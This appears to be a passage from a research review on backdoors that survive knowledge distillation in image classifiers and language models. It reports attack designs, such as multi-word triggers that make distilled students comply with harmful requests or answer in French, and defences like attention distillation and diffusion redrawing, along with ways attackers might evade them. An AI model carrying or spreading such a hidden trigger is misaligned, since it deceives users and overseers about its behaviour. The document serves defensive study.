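Distilling with unusual images did not transfer every backdoor to the student. Two faint patterns that cover the whole picture worked at least 97% of the time in the teachers, but only 0.0% and 0.3% of the time in students distilled with generated images. The grid pattern's success rate also fell to 4.6% when Hong and colleagues used a deeper teacher.

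### A clean teacher and tampered images

In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) left the teacher clean and tampered only with the distillation data. Ordinary poisoning works badly here. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of deer with a white patch in the corner and labels them "frog". The clean teacher still classifies them as deer, so the student is trained on conflicting answers. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded nearly every time when the student learned only from labels (a distillation weight of 0), and almost never when it learned only from the teacher (a weight of 1).

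A clean teacher still makes mistakes, and an attacker can exploit them. Ma and colleagues added patched images that look like deer to a person but that the clean teacher classifies as frogs. The images' labels then match the teacher's predictions, and the student learns to associate the patch with frogs.

They compared eleven ways of manipulating the images. With the six most effective, the student classified 92% to 100% of patched deer as frogs at distillation weights of both 0.5 and 1, the latter of which gives the labels no influence. The test images carried only the patch. A student distilled on clean images made the same mistake at most 4% of the time, so the patch does very little without the poisoned data. The least effective method reached only 13%. Ma and colleagues suggest that students sometimes learn to recognise the manipulation, which the test images lack, instead of the patch.

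Poisoning a tenth of the deer images made the attack succeed about 75% of the time, and poisoning all of them raised that to more than 95%. A tenth of the deer images is about 500, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. In the main experiments, all the deer images were poisoned. Making the student smaller did not prevent the attack, which succeeded at least 99% of the time in students with 3 to 11 million weights.

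These success rates cover one pair of classes, so they are not comparable with rates measured on all non-target classes. The students were also weak classifiers. Even the one distilled on clean images scored 74% to 77%, below the 87% that Turner and colleagues' network reached without augmentation.

Results on ten ImageNet classes are harder to interpret. At a distillation weight of 0.5, students classified 94% to 98% of patched Chihuahuas as Egyptian cats. But students distilled on clean images made the same error 7% to 39% of the time, perhaps partly because the two animals look alike. Another experiment in the same study appears to contradict the main result. The patch worked on only 2% to 19% of otherwise unaltered Chihuahuas, but on more than 90% of images that also carried the manipulation. If the lower figures are right, the ImageNet student mostly learned the manipulation. The CIFAR-10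 experiments are therefore better evidence that a clean teacher does not protect a student from poisoned images.

### Trigger words that appear one at a time

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* independently reached the same explanation for language models. Here the student reads prompts instead of images and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). The paper attributes the failure of six older backdoors to how rare their trigger words were in the distillation data, where they appeared in about 1% of the instructions. One of these backdoors succeeded 93.3% of the time in the teacher and 2.0% in the student.

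The study's own design, T-MTB, combines several words that are each common in distillation text but rarely occur together. The earlier formula for the teacher's score, v(x) = u(x) + b · g(x), helps explain why this could work. With a rare trigger, the detector's response g is close to zero on every clean prompt. With a combined trigger, a prompt that contains just one of the words should activate the detector slightly. The teacher's text still looks normal, but its probabilities shift a little towards the attacker's chosen behaviour, and this shift recurs across thousands of the prompts used to train the student.

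The researchers tested two behaviours, complying with harmful requests and answering in French. The table shows how often each occurred after distillation on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset from which they had also chosen the trigger words.

| Teacher → student | Harmful: teacher, trigger | Harmful: student, trigger | Harmful: student, no trigger | French: teacher, trigger | French: student, trigger | French: student, no trigger |
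|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.2 3B | 99.0% | 23.9% | 1.9% | 92.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B | 96.3% | 25.3% | 5.1% | 89.8% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 98.4% | 63.3% | 45.3% | 82.9% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 98.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 89.8% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The French backdoor transferred clearly. The trigger raised the rate of French answers by 48 to 65 percentage points, even from a Llama teacher to a Mistral student. (The two Llama pairs have identical French results for the student, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

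Two of the four harmful-request results are failures of a different kind, in which most of the student's compliance did not depend on the trigger. The Mistral student complied about as often without the trigger as with it, so it had lost some of its safety training without learning a backdoor. The Qwen student's 63.3% overstates the backdoor's effect, because the trigger added only 18 points. Such students are less useful to an attacker, since anyone who tested them with harmful requests without the trigger would notice the problem.

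The harmful backdoor also noticeably lowered the teacher's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Llama 3.1 teachers scored 55% before the attack and 45% to 47% after it. Their general knowledge scores fell by only two or three points.

To test the explanation, the researchers kept the teacher fixed and removed every instruction containing any of the trigger words. They then gradually put these instructions back, and attack success in the student rose. Most of the increase came from instructions with exactly one of the words, which are far more common than those with two or three. Putting instructions back also enlarged the training set, so a stricter test would replace them with an equal number of instructions without trigger words. Still, a single-word trigger transferred poorly, as expected if the attack depends on the combination of words.

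An attacker does not need to know exactly which dataset the victim will use. With trigger words chosen from Alpaca, the French backdoor succeeded 50.2% of the time in a student distilled on programming instructions, but only 13.4% in one distilled on real chatbot conversations. Maths problems were the main exception. Even with trigger words drawn from four datasets, including the maths one, a student distilled on maths problems answered only 0.8% of triggered prompts in French, so having the trigger words in the distillation data is not always enough. A 2026 version of *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, presented at the ICLR conference, also examines failed transfers and possible defences.

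### The exact trigger or any odd ending

A student that sees the complete trigger could learn the backdoor from the poisoned text alone, without the teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two sources. Their trigger was a meaningless two-letter string meant to produce a fixed one-sentence refusal. They distilled each backdoored teacher on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. They then trained another student on the same prompts without a teacher, pairing the clean prompts with human-written answers and the triggered ones with the refusal.

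They also wanted to know whether a student recognised the trigger or merely reacted to strange text. They tested every model with six other meaningless two-letter strings and calculated its selectivity:

S = refusal rate with the exact trigger − average refusal rate with the six other strings

The string always came at the end of the prompt in one set of experiments and at a random place between words in the other. Each figure below is an average over three teachers.

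| Model family and trigger position | Teacher: trigger / other strings | Distilled student: trigger / other strings | Distilled student's selectivity | Selectivity without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, end | 99.5% / 99.0% | 95.0% / 43.7% | 51.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Llama 3.2, end | 100.0% / 70.6% | 96.9% / 5.8% | 91.0 points | 88.6 points |
| Gemma 3, end | 99.7% / 13.1% | 97.4% / 16.9% | 80.5 points | 77.1 points |
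| Qwen2.5, random | 96.3% / 51.4% | 16.1% / 18.6% | −2.6 points | −1.2 points |
| Llama 3.2, random | 99.5% / 38.3% | 47.4% / 28.4% | 19.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3, random | 99.9% / 14.1% | 79.2% / 25.5% | 53.7 points | 9.8 points |

The Qwen teacher refused almost any prompt that ended in two odd letters. Its student was more precise but still refused 44% of prompts with the wrong letters. The Llama student was far more precise than its teacher and refused almost only when the prompt ended in the exact trigger. Attack success alone would not show these differences, because all three students refused at least 95% of prompts that ended in the trigger.

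When the trigger came at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor nearly as well from the 150 poisoned examples alone as they did with a backdoored teacher. The Qwen student, the smallest at 0.5 billion weights, failed to learn it without a teacher, refusing about 10% of triggered prompts, compared with 95% after full distillation. Sumit and colleagues also trained Qwen students on the teacher's written answers without its probabilities, and these students refused 62%.

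The triggered prompts had the same answer with or without a teacher, so the improvement from 10% to 62% must have come from the 2,850 clean answers. This may be because answers written by a model of the student's own family are easier to imitate than human ones, which leaves the student more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. In that case, the teacher helped the student learn the backdoor without passing on any information about it.

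The training data also determined where in the prompt the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end still refused 44%, 84% and 89% of prompts when it was in the middle. Their students refused 85% to 88% of prompts with the trigger at the end, but only 10% to 14% with it in the middle. Someone who tested only the middle position would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed the backdoor.

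A longer trigger made the student less precise. When the trigger was a complete sentence at the end of the prompt, Qwen students refused 96% of prompts that contained it, but also 56% of prompts that ended in a different polite sentence, compared with 45% for the teachers.

With the two-letter string at the end, 60 triggered prompts were too few for selective transfer in Qwen, but 150 were enough. With no triggered prompts, selectivity stayed within half a percentage point of zero in all three families. This supports the view that an ordinary rare trigger has to appear in the distillation data, but Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals that used the attacker's exact words.

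### The same text with and without probabilities

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, show why the wording matters. They also used a refusal backdoor but distilled on unrelated text, either 3,000 general-knowledge questions or 3,000 number sequences. Some students learned from the teacher's written answers and others from its probabilities on the same material.

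The written answers transferred nothing measurable. Students trained on them refused 1.7% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 2.2% for models that had not undergone distillation. Students trained on the probabilities refused 20.5% on average. The results of matching probabilities varied widely with the trigger and the data:

| Trigger | Gemma 4B, questions | Gemma 4B, numbers | Gemma 2B, questions | Qwen3 1.7B, questions | Qwen3 1.7B, numbers | Qwen3 0.6B, questions |
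|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three common words | 85.5% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 69.0% | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Rare invented word | 41.5% | 10.5% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| First five-digit number | 44.0% | 35.0% | 27.0% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Second five-digit number | 46.0% | 16.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% |

A table in Mansurov and colleagues' paper suggests that the distillation data matter a great deal to whether a backdoor transfers, although they conclude that this depends on the backdoor's structure and not on the data. Common words made the best trigger for all four students distilled on questions, where such words appear often. In the Gemma 4B student, the same trigger fell from 85.5% to 2.0% when the distillation data were number sequences instead of questions, while a trigger that was itself a number reached 35.0%. These results fit the explanation in *Pay Attention to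 the Triggers*.

Whether the student trains on the teacher's written answers or its probabilities also affects how much it can learn about a trigger. Suppose a common word raises the chance that the teacher's answer begins with a refusal from 0.1% to 0.3%. A student trained to match probabilities gets this information with every prompt that contains the word. A student trained on written answers would get about three refusals in 1,000 such prompts instead of one, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance.

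A student can learn a backdoor without the teacher's probabilities if it trains on enough text. Dubiński and colleagues transferred a French-answering backdoor using 90,000 number sequences with the teacher's probabilities. They also trained one student on 4.5 million sequences without the probabilities. That student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and the backdoor's success rate peaked at 17.0% before ending at 8.5%. Mansurov and colleagues' 3,000 examples may have been too few to transfer a backdoor through text.

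This explanation fits the rare triggers less well. The general-knowledge questions should not contain the invented word or, except by accident, the five-digit numbers, yet the Gemma 4B student refused 41.5% to 46.0% of prompts with these triggers. One possible reason is that this student started from the same weights its teacher had before the attack, so training on unrelated data could still move it towards the backdoor. Rare triggers worked less well in the smaller students, which did not start from those weights, but their smaller size could also explain the difference.

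The students may also have become quicker to refuse strange prompts in general, not just those containing the trigger. Consistent with this, some told the user that the invented word was not valid in a database query, or that a five-digit number looked like a typing error. Mansurov and colleagues cannot rule this out because they did not test other invented words, whereas Sumit and colleagues did test control strings. Most experiments also used a single training run.

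None of these students repeated the attacker's exact sentence, so all of them, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts, would have an attack success rate of zero by Sumit and colleagues' measure. The finding that nothing transfers without triggered prompts may therefore hold only for the exact wording. Rescoring Sumit and colleagues' students to count refusals in any wording, while keeping the control strings, could settle the question.

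### From words to images

The language experiments suggest that a trigger transfers more easily when parts of it are common in the distillation data. Image variance already has this property. A closer counterpart to T-MTB would combine several ordinary visual features that seldom appear together, such as a hat, a red background and a tilted horizon. None of these studies tested such a trigger. It might transfer less easily than a set of words, since an image classifier could learn to detect each feature in many forms.

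Checking the teacher for a backdoor is not enough to rule one out in the student, for either language or image models. The Llama and Gemma students learned a backdoor from poisoned prompts and answers without any teacher, and Ma and colleagues' image students learned one while being distilled from a clean teacher.

The finding about trigger position may also apply to images. Ma and colleagues always put the patch in the same corner, so their student models may respond to it only there. A backdoor learned during distillation could then fail when a user shifts or flips the image. Augmenting the distillation images might make the backdoor more tolerant of these changes, as it did with ordinary poisoned data. Ma and colleagues did not test either possibility.

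Training an image student only on the teacher's single predicted label for each image, the equivalent of a written answer, would probably protect it from only some backdoors. Wang and Zhao's backdoor seems to depend at least partly on the teacher's small probabilities, so withholding them should weaken it. The label-only variance attack makes the teacher mislabel high-contrast photographs, and the student would still receive those wrong labels.

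Of the results from language models, transfer through completely unrelated data is the least likely to carry over to image models, because image students in the experiments on surviving backdoors usually do not have the same starting weights as their teachers. Without shared starting weights, the distillation images themselves have to activate the backdoor for it to transfer.

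## Defences against backdoors built to survive

A student image model usually inherits its teacher's backdoor only if the backdoor affects the teacher's outputs or internal features on the distillation images. A defender can therefore repair the teacher before distillation, filter what the student copies, or replace the images. All three approaches have worked in published experiments, though they reduced accuracy on clean images somewhat. Only a few of those experiments used a backdoor designed to survive distillation.

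### Repairing the teacher

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, use distillation to repair a suspect network instead of compressing it. The defender needs a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, which in their main experiments was 5% of the training data. The method has four steps:

1. Copy the suspect network and retrain the copy briefly on the clean images. This weakens the backdoor but often does not remove it.
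2. Freeze the copy and use it as a teacher for the original suspect network.
3. Run both networks on the same clean images and compute attention maps at several depths. An attention map records how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image.
4. Train the suspect network to classify the images correctly and to match the copy's attention maps.

If Fᵢ is the response of channel i, the attention map is:

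A = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

The sum covers all channels in the layer, so the map shows where the layer responds but not which channels do. Dividing each map by its overall size gives a normalised map Q. The suspect network then minimises:

L = CE(true label, suspect network) + β · Σₗ ‖ Qₗ(copy) − Qₗ(suspect network) ‖

Here l runs over the chosen layers, and β sets how closely the suspect network has to match the copy.

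Across six attacks, including a patch, a blended pattern and a reflection, the method lowered the average attack success rate from 99.0% to 7.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Retraining alone lowered the success rate only to 37.4%. When the method used 1% of the training data instead of 5%, the attacks still succeeded 35.9% of the time. Training for too long is also risky, because the suspect network starts to copy what remains of the backdoor in its teacher.

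A teacher trained from scratch on the clean images also removed most of the backdoors, but it had learned less about the task and lowered clean accuracy further. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) likewise found that a retrained copy was the best teacher for repairing encoders, which are networks that turn images into features for other models to use.

It may seem odd that a network can become cleaner than the copy it imitates. Li and colleagues argue that summing over channels corrects the backdoor's neurons even when clean images do not activate them. When they matched the responses channel by channel instead, a patch attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for attention maps. But their formula limits this explanation. The correction that channel i receives from the map is proportional to:

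∂A / ∂Fᵢ = 2Fᵢ

Attention distillation does not directly correct a channel that never activates on clean images. A backdoor that transfers through clean images must cause some activation on them, so attention distillation should be well suited to removing it.

Wang and Zhao tested the method on BackWeak, their gradually learned backdoor. They repaired three CIFAR-10 teachers and trained students from them using response-based distillation. The second column gives the trigger's success rate on students of untampered teachers.

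| Teacher | Trigger alone on student | Student attack success, before → after repair | Teacher clean accuracy, before → after | Student clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 3.7% | 97.5% → 3.3% | 88.0% → 70.7% | 89.8% → 85.7% |
| VGG-16 | 3.4% | 99.3% → 3.2% | 86.1% → 77.1% | 88.9% → 86.3% |
| RegNetY | 11.9% | 96.6% → 9.8% | 87.3% → 63.0% | 89.3% → 83.9% |

After the repair, the trigger worked no better than it did on students of untampered teachers, so no measurable backdoor remained. Even the 9.8% for RegNetY is below the trigger-only rate. Wang and Zhao attribute this to retraining and realigning the network, which easily erases the small output shifts that let their backdoor transfer.

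However, the repair lowered the ResNet-34 teacher's clean accuracy by 17 points. The repaired teacher's student was 15 points more accurate than the teacher itself, presumably because it also learned from the true labels. A student of the unrepaired teacher had scored 90.1% with a distillation weight of only 0.1, so training on the labels alone would probably have produced a better classifier than distilling from the repaired teacher.

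A gentler repair might reduce clean accuracy less. Li and colleagues recommend raising β until clean accuracy falls to the lowest level the defender will accept, and Wang and Zhao report only one result per teacher. Repairing an untampered teacher with the same settings would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from the method rather than from removing the backdoor.

Detecting triggered images was less successful. The SCALE-UP detector multiplies an image's pixel values and flags the image if the network's confidence stays stable. With BackWeak, confidence fell similarly for clean and triggered images, so the detector could not tell them apart.

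*Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the repair by also matching how attention maps at different depths relate to one another. Across six attacks, the average attack success rate was 2.4%, compared with 5.7% for neural attention distillation and 6.3% for retraining alone. The advantage was clearest with only 1% of the training data, where clean accuracy was 76.6% instead of 64.1%. The 94.85% reduction that the paper highlights is relative and comes from a single attack, whose success rate fell from 2.33% to 0.12%. The six attacks were ordinary ones, so it is uncertain whether the extension would repair a BackWeak teacher with fewer drawbacks.

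### Filtering the features that the student copies

RobustKD, introduced in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), filters the teacher's features during distillation without changing its weights. Chen and colleagues observed that feature values, which are the network's internal responses to an image, vary at least 30% more in backdoored networks than in clean ones. They suggest that this is because a backdoored network concentrates on the small area where the trigger would be.

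RobustKD adds a correction to the teacher's features F:

F′ = F + m · p

Here p has the same shape as the features, and m sets the size of the correction. The defender adjusts the correction on clean images to minimise:

L = CE(true label, prediction from F′) + Var(F′)

The first term keeps the features useful for classification, and the second makes them less variable. The student then learns to match F′ instead of F.

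Chen and colleagues tested two attacks that survive feature-based distillation. CKD targets this kind of distillation and trains a trigger to push selected neurons towards a fixed value. The latent backdoor attack, originally designed to survive the adaptation of a trained network to a new task (transfer learning), ties the trigger to the network's intermediate features. Across 12 combinations of dataset, teacher and student, RobustKD reduced CKD's average success rate in the students from 84.6% to 6.8%, and the latent backdoor's from 71.3% to 4.7%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 to 6.1 points. Because RobustKD does not alter the trigger, these low rates also suggest that the triggers have little effect without a backdoor, whereas a universal adversarial perturbation would probably have kept working.

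It is less clear why the method works. The correction starts from features averaged over many images. If it stays the same for every image, it cancels out when the student compares two images:

F′(x₁) − F′(x₂) = F(x₁) − F(x₂)

The student could then still learn how the backdoor makes the teacher respond differently to different clean images. It would be useful to test RobustKD on BackWeak, whose gradual training may hide a backdoor among ordinary features without raising their variance much.

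The method works only for feature-based distillation, and it has to correct every layer that the student copies. When Chen and colleagues corrected only the last one, attack success stayed at about 20% or more. They also chose m partly by measuring attack success, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do. However, the method removed at least 70% of the backdoor's effect at every value of m they tried. Some of the accuracy figures need checking, because several undefended students score exactly 100% on GTSRB, higher than their teachers.

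### Averaging several teachers

A defender can also weaken a backdoor by distilling from several teachers. In *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025) averaged the outputs of seven backdoored networks. They trained an intermediate network on the average and then distilled a small student from it, using clean images both times. The attack success rate fell to about 2.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on MNIST.

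These experiments used ordinary patches and blended images, which distillation from a single teacher usually removes anyway. Averaging might still help against a backdoor that transfers. If only one of seven teachers raises the target class's score by d(x) on a clean image, the average rises by only:

d(x) / 7

The protection would be much weaker if several suppliers had started from the same backdoored model. The main drawback is having to obtain seven independent models, which Heydari and colleagues consider worthwhile mainly for medical, military and other high-stakes uses.

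### Redrawing the training images

*Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data* (Struppek, Hentschel and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence for cases where the training images may contain a trigger. The defender first trains a teacher model on these images as usual. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, then produces a new version of each image that keeps the subject but redraws the details, so a small trigger usually disappears. Finally, the defender trains a student model on the new images, using both their labels and the teacher's outputs.

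The teacher helps because the new images keep their old labels, which can be wrong. Suppose an attacker added a patch to a picture of a dog and labelled it "cat". The new picture shows a dog without the patch but is still labelled "cat". Because the patch is gone, the teacher gives "dog" most of the probability, which counteracts the wrong label.

The table shows attack success rates for ResNet-101 networks on two subsets of ImageNet, one with 10 classes (ImageNette) and one with 100. The cartoon trigger is a faint Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image.

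| Trigger | 10 classes: original images | 10 classes: new images, no teacher | 10 classes: new images and teacher | 100 classes: original images | 100 classes: new images, no teacher | 100 classes: new images and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 92.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 95.9% | 62.9% | 0.4% |
| Black patch | 95.7% | 23.7% | 1.5% | 94.4% | 67.8% | 0.7% |
| Faint noise | 96.9% | 10.9% | 3.1% | 91.1% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
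| Faint cartoon | 85.4% | 4.1% | 18.8% | 80.0% | 1.9% | 84.3% |
| Blue patch | 99.9% | 98.6% | 97.5% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Combining new images with a teacher worked well against most patches and the noise, and kept clean accuracy within about three points of ordinary training. Without the teacher, clean accuracy on the 100 classes was only about 53%.

The two failures have different causes. The diffusion model tended to reproduce the striking blue patch, so the trigger stayed in the training data. The cartoon backdoor almost disappeared when students trained on the new images alone, but returned when they also learned from the teacher. Struppek and colleagues found that the new images often contained pink areas or flower-like patches. These traces apparently activated the teacher's backdoor, and the student then learned it from the teacher's outputs.

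The cartoon result suggests that redrawing images would not reliably protect a student from a BackWeak teacher. The teacher's outputs carry a backdoor signal even on ordinary photographs, and the redrawn images resemble ordinary photographs. Struppek and colleagues did not test this kind of backdoor.

Liu and colleagues' variance trigger would probably survive too, because of a step that corrects the colours of the new images. If x is the original image and x̂ the new one, the corrected image is:

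x̂′ = σ(x) · (x̂ − μ(x̂)) / σ(x̂) + μ(x)

Here μ is the mean of an image's pixel values and σ is their standard deviation. The corrected image has the same standard deviation, and so the same variance, as the original. A high-contrast image of a dog that an attacker has labelled "airplane" would keep both its contrast and its label. Giving all the new images the same standard deviation should avoid this problem, though it might lower clean accuracy.

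Generating each new image takes just under a second, so redrawing the full ImageNet training set would take about 15 days on a single processor.

### Comparing the teacher with trusted labels

Some simpler checks follow from how the surviving backdoors work. The effects of these checks are mostly predictions, because the studies of these backdoors did not test the checks as defences.

A practitioner can run the teacher on images with trusted labels, group its mistakes by predicted label, and look for a shared property such as high contrast, a colour tint or rotation. This should catch the label-only variance attack. If the attacker relabelled 1% of the training set, about ten of 1,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images should lie above the variance threshold, and about nine of those should not show airplanes. If the teacher labels nearly all nine as airplanes, that is unlikely to be chance. The check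 takes little computation, but it needs trusted labels, including some for unusual images.

Sorting images by a single statistic might miss a less obvious property. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could combine several image statistics, in which case sorting by any one of them might not reveal a pattern. The clean-label variance attack would also be harder to find, because it reduces the teacher's clean accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

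That attack may be more dangerous than the low transfer rates quoted earlier suggest. *INK* reports success rates in distilled students of 94.3% to 98.8% on CIFAR-10 and 94.4% to 96.0% on GTSRB. The lower rates come from another version of the work, and the two sets of figures differ too much to rely on either without replication. If the higher figures are right, the teacher probably gives the target class extra probability on high-contrast images even when it predicts the correct label. Practitioners should therefore compare the probabilities as well as the labels.

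Counting how often the teacher predicts each class should expose Wang and Zhao's version of ADBA, whose teacher strongly favoured the target class. It would probably miss BackWeak, whose teachers came within a few percentage points of the correct share of target-class predictions. It would also miss a teacher like the one in the simplified SCAR attack, if that teacher behaves normally on clean images.

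### Relying less on the teacher

Wang and Zhao found with BackWeak that lowering the distillation weight reduces what a student can inherit from its teacher. Lowering the temperature can have a similar effect. A lower weight should also help against the label-only variance attack, because the true labels conflict with the teacher's mistakes. The practitioner loses some of the benefit of a good teacher, and neither change protects against a universal adversarial perturbation.

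Relying more on the labels also makes the student more vulnerable to poisoned labels, as Ma and colleagues found when they distilled from a clean teacher. A low distillation weight is therefore sensible only when the labels are more trustworthy than the teacher. Ma and colleagues conclude that practitioners need to know where the distillation data come from, even when they trust the teacher.

A more selective option is to ignore the teacher's output whenever it predicts the wrong label. This should remove most of what a student learns from the label-only variance attack, while discarding little useful information. It would probably not stop BackWeak, which seems to work partly through small probabilities in the teacher's output for images it classifies correctly.

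*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) describes a related defence for language models. The defence monitors the teacher's probabilities during distillation and, when they look anomalous, replaces them with those from a control. An image version would need a control such as a second teacher from an independent supplier.

### Giving every image the same contrast

Normalising each image's contrast should stop a variance trigger, because raising the contrast would no longer change the variance that reaches the network. The practitioner would have to normalise images before giving them to the teacher or the student, both during distillation and when the student is in use.

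When a practitioner gives every image the same contrast, the value they choose matters. A backdoored teacher assigns images to the target class when their variance exceeds a threshold, so if the chosen variance is above it, the teacher may assign almost all of them to that class. A typical variance is well below the threshold, so the teacher should classify the images normally and give the student no sign of the rule. Fixing the mean brightness as well would also block the version of the attack that uses the ratio of variance to mean.

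Normalisation takes almost no computation, but it removes information about lighting, and the teacher may be less accurate on images with unfamiliar contrast. It would not stop a patch, a rotation or a statistic based on spatial frequencies from working as a trigger. It would probably have little effect on BackWeak, because changing the contrast leaves a faint pattern in place.

### Testing the student

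A student can have a working backdoor even if its teacher tests clean. In both the simplified SCAR attack and Ma and colleagues' experiments, the trigger worked on students but not on their teachers.

A defender does not know the trigger, but can alter clean images in many simple ways and count how often the student predicts each class. For example, if raising the contrast step by step makes the student label images of many different classes as airplanes, it may have learned the variance rule. Adding patches in several positions, tinting the images and rotating them would test for other simple triggers. These tests take little compute, but they would miss a faint optimised pattern that the defender did not try.

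Training a second student on the same images, but without the suspect teacher, can help show where a suspicious pattern came from. If the pattern works only on the distilled student, the teacher probably passed on a backdoor. If it works equally well on both students, the cause may be a natural weakness or poisoned data, and telling these apart would require a third network trained on data from an independent source. The main drawback is the extra training, though student networks are usually small.

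### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that were not designed to resist the defence. To test attention distillation against a simple countermeasure, Li and colleagues moved the trigger patch to the centre of the image, where the object usually is, so that it would shift the network's attention less. Their defence still reduced attack success to 5.8%, while retraining alone left it at 90.8%. An attacker who trained the network to keep its attention maps normal would be a harder test. Wang and Zhao leave the design of a transferable backdoor that resists such repairs to future research.

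Chen and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom by adding a term to CKD that keeps the teacher's feature variance low, which hides the signal that RobustKD uses. Attack success in the students rose to between 12.9% and 19.4%, enough to matter in some applications but still far below the rate without a defence.

Studies from 2026 report mixed results for related defences. *GARD* (2026) repairs models that link images with text, and was tested against two attackers who knew the procedure and its settings. One simulated the repair while creating the backdoor, and the other tried to suppress the signals that guide the repair. The paper reports that the defence mitigated both attacks, and attributes this to repeated searches for backdoor behaviour that do not rely on one fixed pattern.

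Defences that redraw an image with a diffusion model did worse. *ODPure* (2026) describes one for object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a picture. The paper tried a plain white patch as a trigger that the defence might fail to remove, and in one test the attack still succeeded 62.3% of the time. The paper explains that such a patch has little fine texture for noise to disrupt, so the diffusion model can mistake it for part of the scene. Struppek and colleagues' method handled white patches well but failed on blue ones, so the vulnerable colours apparently depend on the method.

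A faint trigger can also survive redrawing. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested its attack against DataElixir, a diffusion-based defence. DataElixir lowered the attack success rate from 98.3% to 78.3% on a subset of CIFAR-10, and from 72.4% to 51.2% on ten ImageNet classes.

Optimised triggers may be especially hard to remove by purification. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) studied adversarial perturbations, not backdoors. Several purification methods stopped ordinary perturbations, but perturbations optimised to survive one method also tended to survive others. An attacker may therefore not need to know which purifier the defender uses.

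*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) considers an inspector who poses as a customer, orders a model and compares it with clean reference models. A supplier who knows the method can train a backdoored model to match a clean model's outputs on clean images.

This countermeasure creates a conflict for an attacker who also wants the backdoor to reach a distilled student. The closer the teacher's outputs on clean images are to those of a clean model, the less a student can learn about the backdoor from them. Altered internal features could still affect a student trained with feature-based distillation, and the small differences that remain in the outputs might be enough to pass the backdoor to other students. An attacker who uses a universal adversarial perturbation avoids the conflict, because that trigger does not need a backdoored teacher.
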